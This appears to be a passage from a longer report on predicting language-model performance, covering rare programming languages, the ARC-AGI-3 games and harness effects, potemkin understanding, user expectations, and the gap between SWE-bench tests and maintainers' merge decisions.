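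Sharma and Chopra also ran the 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. This control is important because an earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* compared scores in the rare languages with scores of 85 to 95% on HumanEval and MBPP, which contain different problems. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in both languages, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79. The paper reports no Python or JavaScript scores for o4-mini, the fifth model.

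In the rare languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest level. The best result was GPT-5.4's 11.2% in Befunge-98, or nine problems. The best scores in the other languages were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and 0% in Whitespace.

Several kinds of help made little difference. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Giving GPT-5.4 eight independent attempts at each problem, and counting the problem as solved if any attempt worked, raised its average over the five languages from 1.5% to 2.5%. Letting it revise its answer up to five times with feedback from the interpreter raised its score from 2.5% to 6.2% in Brainfuck and from 2.5% to 11.2% in Befunge-98. These gains may be inflated, because the feedback included the correct outputs for the test cases used for scoring.

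Examples helped more in a language close to a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) tested four other rare languages, including Pyth, which derives from Python. Sharma and Chopra report that examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. The models may have been able to connect the Pyth examples to Python, whereas Brainfuck has little in common with Python.

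Sharma and Chopra write that their examples did not reveal solutions to scored problems, but the examples they list are from the scored set, such as adding two integers. A model that copied all three would have scored 3.8%, yet all five models scored zero in Whitespace. Either the list is wrong, or the models failed to reproduce programs they had just seen. The second would suggest that they had trouble writing the characters as well as solving the problems.

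The *EsoLang-Bench* project page concluded from the low scores that code generation relies on memorised training data rather than genuine programming reasoning. The follow-up makes this conclusion hard to defend for the best models.

### Letting the model write and run code

In the follow-up, Sharma and colleagues gave models the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each model now worked as an agent that could edit files, use a command line, run its programs as often as it liked and keep its files from one problem to the next. It could submit three programs per problem and was shown only how its submissions did on the tests, not the test inputs or correct outputs.

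Only GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 took part in both trials. The table shows the percentage of the 80 problems that each solved.

| Language | GPT-5.4, single answer | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, single answer | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 100 | Not run | 98.8 | Not run |
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 98.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31.3 |
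| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Averaged over the four rare languages, the agent setup closed almost the whole gap to Python for GPT-5.4 and about a tenth of it for Kimi K2.5. Sharma and colleagues ran each agent three times on each language, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two between runs.

The two papers may have used different interpreters, because a sample Shakespeare solution in the first contains a plain number, which the instructions in the second list as invalid. They may also have used different versions of the Kimi model, which the second paper identifies as "kimi-k2-thinking". Neither difference could plausibly account for a rise from near zero to near 100%. However, the same research group, Lossfunk, produced both papers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

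The best agents succeeded in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 largely by avoiding writing in these rare languages directly. For Brainfuck, they wrote a Python program that generated the code, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. On the fourth problem, adding two integers, its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a Python generator that tracked memory cells, negative signs and decimal digits, and the resulting 24,500-character program passed every test. It reused the generator on later problems.

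To measure how much this strategy mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two best agents write Brainfuck directly. GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. Python was not essential to the strategy. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems when it wrote its generators in JavaScript and 79 when it wrote them in Rust, while Opus 4.6 solved 63 and 55.

The ban on generators also removed the agents' command line, which they could have used for other things, such as writing test scripts. The loss of metaprogramming may therefore explain only part of the drop. Still, 29 problems is 36%, far above the 6.2% that GPT-5.4 reached with five rounds of feedback. Working as an agent apparently helped even without a generator.

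### Why the single answers failed

The low scores in the first trial have at least four possible explanations. The models may have no programming skill that transfers beyond familiar languages. They may have the skill but not have learned the notation. They may have learned the notation but make errors in long, low-level programs. Or they may need the results of running their programs before they can correct them.

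GPT-5.4 must have some transferable skill, because it went from solving almost none of the problems to nearly all of them without further training. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may have none, since each solved only four of the 80 Brainfuck problems as an agent. However, Kimi K2.5 scored 31.3% in Whitespace, which suggests that some of its skill does transfer.

The kinds of error GPT-5.4 made suggest that its main obstacle was unfamiliar notation in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, and execution in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. In the first three languages, 70 to 100% of its single answers were not valid programs. Its Whitespace answers, for example, often contained visible text, which the interpreter rejected. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15 to 20% of its answers were invalid, and the most common failure was a program that ran but gave the wrong output.

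As in long agent tasks, small error rates compound over a long program. A model that gets each character right with 99.99% probability would write 1,884 characters without an error 83% of the time, but 24,500 characters only 9% of the time. A generator produces the long program mechanically, so the model only has to get the much shorter generator right.

For some models, the main obstacle was something other than a lack of feedback. Sharma and colleagues varied how many times an agent could run its programs on each problem, from three to unlimited. Opus 4.6 solved more problems when it had more runs. Haiku 4.5 solved almost none at any limit, and Sonnet 4.6 improved with more runs in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck.

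They also tested whether weaker agents lacked the idea of using a generator or the ability to build one. Some agents received written advice on the strategy, and others also received a small collection of helper code, without solutions to any of the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems the agents solved.

| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
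| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the strategy once they had working parts for it, but they could not reliably build those parts themselves. The Brainfuck helper code handled much of the task, including decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, so what remained was much closer to ordinary Python programming.

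These comparisons don't isolate rarity in training as the cause, since most of the rare languages are also difficult by design. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone cannot explain the sharp drop in performance, because leading models do well on olympiad mathematics and have contributed to new mathematical results. Those successes show that the models can solve hard problems in familiar forms, but not that Brainfuck would be easy for them if it were common. The project counts don't establish rarity as the cause either. Befunge-98 had fewer projects than Whitespace (86 against 125), yet the single answers were best in Befunge-98 and worst in Whitespace.

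Sharma and Chopra propose a better test, in which researchers create a small artificial language and vary how much of it a model sees during training. If only the exposure changes, any difference in scores must come from it. A test requiring less work would translate an easy language into new symbols and a hard one into familiar words, then compare all four combinations of difficulty and notation. This would separate the effect of notation from that of difficulty, but not fully from that of training.

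### Predicting the rare form from the common one

Scores on the common form of these problems were almost useless for predicting scores on the rare form. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems in Python and Kimi K2.5 solved 79, but they averaged 99.7% and 11.3%, respectively, as agents in the rare languages. When nearly every model solves nearly every problem, you can't tell from the scores which models are more skilled than the problems require.

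Sharma and colleagues compared the agents' average scores in the four rare languages with the agents' published scores on other benchmarks. Harder benchmarks in familiar settings were more informative about the rare-language scores.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Four rare languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2 | 75.1 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
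| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 59.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 60.0 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 41.8 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 50.8 | 11.3 |

They emphasise that the rare-language scores range over 88 points and the SWE-bench Verified scores over less than 7. But scores in a narrow range can still indicate how the models rank. The correlation with the rare-language scores, calculated from the table, is 0.71 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.86 for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both figures are very uncertain because they are based on six agents.

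Despite the correlation of 0.86, a straight line that predicts the rare-language average from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score is off by 15 points on average, even for the six agents it was fitted to. It predicts 57% for GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 32.5%, and 32% for Kimi K2.5, which scored 11.3%. An evaluator could use it to guess which agents will do well, but not to decide whether a particular agent is good enough.

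A model's score on the common form of a skill therefore sets no useful limit on its score on the rare form. Neither that score nor a first score on the rare form limits what the model can do after a little learning. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 rose from 2.5% to 98.8%, and Sonnet 4.6 rose from 15% to 80% with only advice and generic helper code. An evaluator can't tell which of these scores is relevant without knowing what tools and help a model will have.

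Learning during a test also creates a problem for sparse testing. The methods in earlier sections treat a model's chance of solving an item as fixed, whichever other items the evaluator runs. An agent that keeps its files can reuse code from earlier problems, so its chance of success depends on what it has already done. Opus 4.6 solved all of the first 20 Brainfuck problems but only 44 of the other 60, or 73%, because the later problems were harder. A random sample would avoid the bias of testing only the easier early problems, but it would give the agent fewer chances to build up useful code than the full set.

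These problems matter to companies that use their own programming languages, configuration formats or software tools, which are rare in public training data because they are private. Such a company could test a model on ten randomly chosen tasks of its own, with the documentation and tools the model would have in actual use. Ten tasks are too few for a precise score, but enough to distinguish a model that solves 80% of such tasks from one that solves 5%. If the score is low, the company could run the tasks again with some helper code to see whether the model can use it.

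## ARC-AGI-3: games made to be new to every model

The rare-language experiments posed ordinary programming problems in an unusual form. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be new in both form and content. The ARC Prize Foundation, which also made the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, released them in March 2026, when every leading language model scored below 1%. In September, one model scored 99.9% under favourable test conditions. Either result would have been hard to predict from scores on other benchmarks.

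### The games and the scoring rule

A player in ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes its last action, and the grid changes in response. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player has to discover the rules and goals by acting, and later levels combine what it learned in earlier ones.

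The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers tried to make the games new. They used no words, numbers or cultural symbols, avoided similarities to existing video games, and compared the games with one another. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. A model is therefore much less likely to have trained on the private games than on a language that is merely rare on the web. The private games are also harder and share few rules with the public ones.

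ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level on their first encounter with it. ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play without instructions, and kept only the games that met this threshold. Six or more people solved many of the games, but a typical person would probably fail some of them.

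The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so a completed level is worth at least about 4%. Unfinished levels score zero.

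Later levels count more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1/21 and the last 6/21. A cap prevents a model from making up for missed levels by being very efficient on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

### The gap at launch

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored about 98% on ARC-AGI-1, one of the five benchmarks BenchPress found most useful as probes. The model's preview version scored 0.37% on the new games. The table shows the launch scores reported by the news site The Decoder and the scores in ARC Prize's paper, as revised in April.

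| Model | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

None of the explicit methods in earlier sections could have predicted these scores. BenchPress needs some models' scores on the target benchmark, and there were none. ADeLe doesn't need them, but it rates the text of a question, and these games have no text. People could still make the common informal inference that models that write software, win mathematics contests and solve grid puzzles should cope with a game that takes a person a few minutes, but at launch this was badly wrong.

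Part of the reason may be that the 98% on ARC-AGI-1 overstated how well models handle new puzzles. ARC Prize suspects that leading models have trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Its prompt to Gemini 3 Deep Think gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that familiarity affected its score.

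### Why scores near zero cannot be correlated

When a test is too hard for everyone, the scores bunch near zero and no longer show who is better. Psychologists call this a floor effect. In the table above, Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first between March and April. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.4, although they are supposed to measure the same thing. With four models and so little agreement, a correlation between either column and another benchmark would be meaningless.

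These scores reflect very little successful play. If every game had six levels, a model could score 0.5% by finishing only the first level in six of the 55 test games with as few actions as the human baseline, or in 23 games with twice as many actions. First levels are deliberately easy, and even random play sometimes completes one, so a little luck could change the models' ranking.

BenchPress's logit scale would make this problem worse because it stretches differences between scores near zero. On that scale, the step from 0.1% to 0.5% is as large as the step from 50% to 83%, so a predictor would treat a few lucky levels as a major difference in ability.

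A floor can also hide real progress. Suppose that finishing a level takes five separate insights, and that a model's chance of each one rises from 30% to 90% over several releases. Its chance of finishing the level then rises from 0.2% to 59%, with most of the gain coming at the end. Steady improvement in the underlying skills could therefore look like a sudden jump in the score, though nobody has shown that the games work this way.

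### From 1.5% to 62.7%

Scores rose from near zero within months. Alberto's essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*, published on 24 July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same kind of minimal test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

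The early scores in this series are not strictly comparable with the rest. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information from one turn to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt might have raised some of their scores, but it can hardly explain a rise to 62.7%.

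ARC-AGI-3 scores are now far enough apart to compare its ranking of models with those of general indices. But each record-holder from Opus 4.8 to Astra was newer than the one before, so we would learn little from finding that the rankings agree.

Models released closer together make a better test, and the evidence from them is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both score 90% or more on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8% and Opus 5 scores 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives around 20% for Anthropic's Fable-class models, 10 points below Opus 5. Yet Strands Agents, which develops software for running agents, describes Opus 5 as weaker than Fable 5. The 20% figure is also uncertain, since Fable 5 had no published result as of September, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. There are too few comparable scores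 to calculate a useful correlation with a general index.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the reasoning between actions. When the record gets too long, it condenses older material, which OpenAI calls compaction. Astra's scores differ greatly between the two harnesses.

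| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than it did without the adapter at maximum effort. On the combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, runs with the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same rules again.

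In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its replies, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize does not offer an explanation, and checking this one would require comparing the notes from the two sets of runs.

OpenAI had already argued in July that the official test put its models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game with two settings enabled. Under official conditions, no leading model had solved more than the first level. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the model's overall score with those settings at 38.3%, which would have placed it ahead of Opus 5. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, replied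 that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark. He accepted that using different settings for different providers makes comparisons less even.

The order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 therefore depends on the harness, and so does the size of any improvement. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9%, which was scored with context management, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was scored in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra raised the score from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points. With context management, the score rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, or 62 points. The second comparison is rougher because OpenAI ran its own test. The 38.3% and the 7.8% may also come from different games, since OpenAI's title claims a tripling but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8.

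A prediction of "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" is therefore incomplete until it names a harness. A forecaster who predicted the Standard score perfectly would miss the best adapter score by 37 points, eight times BenchPress's median error. No fixed correction would work, because the harness's effect varies by game. ARC Prize tested Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built using three public games. The score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0% on another. The rise also shows that a zero at launch did not always mean that the model lacked the ability, although the designers had built some of their own understanding of such games into the harness.

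The right harness depends on the use that the evaluator wants to predict. A company that will run Astra with OpenAI's context management should use the adapter score. The Standard score is better for comparing providers under equal conditions, and for now it is also more informative about differences between strong models. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, so scores on the benchmark have gone from near the bottom of the scale to near the top, where there is little room to show such differences.

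### What could explain the rise

ARC Prize attributes the gains mainly to better reasoning. It observed Opus 5 translating games into algebra and Astra keeping compact notes on objects, rules and plans. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra worked out the rules quickly, since blind search would have taken many more actions. The result does not show whether Astra could do the same in an unfamiliar kind of environment, because a model that had practised thousands of similar games could also be quick.

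Opus 5's developers could have given it such practice, as The Decoder notes, because the format was public while they were working on the model. The best evidence that they may have done so comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, but a few games on one person's benchmark cannot establish whether Anthropic trained the model on them.

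In a 2025 preview competition, a small specialised neural network that learned which actions change the picture won with 12.58% on three hidden games. No general language model came close at launch, though those models were tested on different games. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs, the team behind that network, won the main ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. If his report is right, a system built for these games can score above 70% on private ones, so a high score alone is weak evidence of broad ability. He also reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter, but this adds little information because its predecessor was already at the ceiling.

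Better memory handling explains the difference between Astra's two scores, since the model was the same. It cannot explain the whole rise in scores since March, because scores also rose within the Standard harness. But some of that improvement may have come from models getting better at writing useful notes. ARC Prize could measure how much memory handling contributed by running Opus 4.6 with today's prompt and with Anthropic's own context management. If its score stayed near zero, better memory handling would explain little of the progress since March.

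Researchers could separate practice from general progress by testing models on games that differ from ARC-AGI-3 in more than their rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text instead of grids. The match is imperfect because some of the original puzzles are spatial. But if newer models led older ones by as much on private text games of this kind as on ARC-AGI-3, practice with coloured grids could not explain the lead. Researchers could also train all models on the same set of invented grid games before testing them, as Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt did for ordinary benchmarks. If the older models then caught up, the newer models' lead would have come largely from practice.

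## From correct answers to use in practice

Even someone who can predict a benchmark score perfectly must still infer how the model will perform in use, because few people care about the benchmark for its own sake. Someone who asks a model to define a concept usually wants to know whether it can use the concept. A company that looks up a SWE-bench Verified score wants to know whether the model can write code that the company can add to its own software. A biosecurity evaluator who asks a model about virology wants to know how much it could help a person in a laboratory. Researchers have compared each of these tests with more direct measures of what people want to know.

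### Explaining a concept and applying it

An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a subject, yet it works reasonably well for people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this is because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will both define and write haiku incorrectly, so a single question can expose the mistake.

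To state the argument formally, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f gives each text a 1 if it counts the text as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

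A person who gets every text in S right must therefore have the correct interpretation. This guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. The exam is as valid for models as for people if F_l is the same as F_h. But if F_l also contains an interpretation that is correct on S and wrong elsewhere, a model can pass the exam and still misapply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages.

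Suppose that people either understand haiku or believe in the 5-8-5 pattern.

| Question | Person who understands | Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Possible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the syllable pattern? | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Is this 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Is this 5-8-5 poem a haiku? | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The first question is enough to tell the two people apart, but it can't be used to predict the model's mistake on the third. Random sampling still works within an exam. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of the others right. But it is doubtful that the score also predicts how well the model will use the concept in other ways.

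The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model got a definition right, the researchers checked whether it could also recognise examples of the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example.

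| Task, after a correct definition | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Writing an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The paper's figure of 0.55 for recognising examples is twice the error rate, scaled so that 1 corresponds to guessing between two answers. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the doubling for making the numbers look worse. The post then halves the rates for all three tasks, but according to the paper only the first was doubled, so the 40% figures should not be halved.

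The post's other criticisms are more serious. Students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues added correctly classified examples to the keystone set, but this improved performance on further examples only modestly. They also did not test people on the same tasks. They show mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but these do not establish how often people would fail overall. A human comparison is especially important under the formal definition, because a single wrong answer makes f differ from f\*, and people who understand a concept also make mistakes.

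In two further experiments, models judged their own output. In one, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether what it had written was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In the other, models wrote new questions related to an MMLU question they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded the answers. They also graded answers they had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, compared with 50% for random grading.

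Mancoridis and colleagues regard the second result as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since the experiment misses mistakes that the model itself approves. But the count would also include cases where a model tried to write a wrong answer and accidentally wrote a right one, which doesn't necessarily mean that it misunderstood the concept. The two experiments also rank the models differently. On the second, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, with 33% unexpected grades compared with 23%.

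These models are all old, but newer work finds similar gaps on some tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise a character's mental state with how well they use it to answer questions about the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, SimpleToM, accuracy was 21 to 72 points lower on the applied questions. A Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but got only 27.5% of the applied questions right. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better on the applied questions. Giving the models help closed part of the gap, so some of it reflects elicitation.

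*KLEAR* (2026) separates knowledge from application more directly, using Korean questions that need the same knowledge but different amounts of application. None of the eight models did better at the highest level of application than at the middle one. When the researchers supplied the required knowledge, all but one model got at least 83% right at the middle level, but accuracy at the highest level ranged from 63% to 94%. Telling the models how to apply the knowledge raised accuracy at the highest level by another 3 to 15 percentage points. Missing knowledge therefore explains only part of the failures. *PotARCin* (2026) extends the approach to ARC-style grid puzzles, where a model has to define a rule and use it in several ways.

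Definition questions, like the Python problems in the rare-language experiments, are so easy that an evaluator can't use them to predict which models will apply the concepts well. To find out whether a model can edit a poem, the evaluator should give it poems to edit.

### What people infer from one answer

Most people ask a model a few questions and form an impression of what else it can do, without ever calculating a prediction from a score matrix. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these impressions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

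For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, should not affect anyone's opinion of its arithmetic. The changes people did make were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model the researchers trained on the judgements, predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether an estimate would change. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

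These habits come from judging other people and can mislead when applied to a model. After Llama 2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity, participants expected it to solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it failed. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football problem but not in an almost identical one.

A more capable model can be worse in use if people trust it with tasks it can't do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users give the first model only arithmetic but trust the second with all mathematics, the second will make more mistakes.

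To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. If b is the chance that people give to a correct answer, and y is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it isn't, a question contributes

y·b + α·(1 − y)·(1 − b)

The total is then divided by its maximum, so a perfect score is 1. A higher α puts more weight on wrong answers. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). The table shows the scores of three of the eight models for users with different thresholds.

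| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

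The evidence for this is weaker than the reversal suggests. At the 99% threshold, α is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong and is close to the average of 1 − b on those questions. BERT estimated that people would give roughly a 62% chance of success to the questions GPT-4 got wrong and 61% to those Alpaca got wrong, a difference small enough to be chance. These figures are also estimates of beliefs rather than the choices of actual users.

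Dividing by the maximum also removes the number of mistakes from the score. If one model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and another gets 600 wrong, they can have the same score at the 99% threshold, but a user who relied on both for every question would get three times as many wrong answers from the second. The table shows that people were too confident about the wrong answers of both strong and weak models, but not that users would get more wrong answers from GPT-4.

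Benchmark names can encourage the same overgeneralisation. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) warns that people understand "reasoning" in a model as they would in a person, and assume that related abilities come with it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) advises researchers not to simply apply tests designed for humans to language models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about half of the articles discussed whether the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and nearly all had some weakness in this respect.

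### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real problems in open-source software and uses automated tests to check a model's repair. In practice, a developer submits a repair as a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares passing the tests with meeting the maintainers' standard for merging.

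METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request. The main analysis counted every pull request that failed the tests as rejected.

Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, METR also gave them 47 human repairs that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the models' test scores. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the repairs that passed the tests.

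For example, suppose a model passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks and the maintainers accept 18 of those repairs. The adjusted rate is 18% divided by 0.68, or about 26%, which is 24 points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap would be 32 points. In METR's data, the unadjusted gap averaged 35 points, and acceptance rates were a third to a half of test scores.

The human baseline is uncertain. With 47 repairs, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. In the example, the adjusted gap would then be between about 17 and 28 points. The gap would remain, but its size is less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points implies.

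Some rejections concerned style or a project's coding standards, but maintainers also found repairs that broke other code or failed to fix the original problem. The maintainers could not run the usual automated checks, which may have affected their decisions, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the models' repairs easier to accept.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check a particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR had maintainers review a few repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid repair for only one task. The sample was small and not random, so it can't establish how common the problem is across the benchmark.

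METR's estimates of the models' 50% time horizons suggest that the gap differs between models, so a company probably can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every test score.

| Model | By automated tests | By maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (early version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
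| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by automated tests but ties for last by maintainers' decisions, perhaps because its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. These estimates are rough, since most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and some of the horizons fall outside the data's range. Still, they suggest that a proxy may not even rank models correctly. The evidence on progress over time is weaker. Acceptance rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but much of this difference disappeared when METR included only models that were the best when released.

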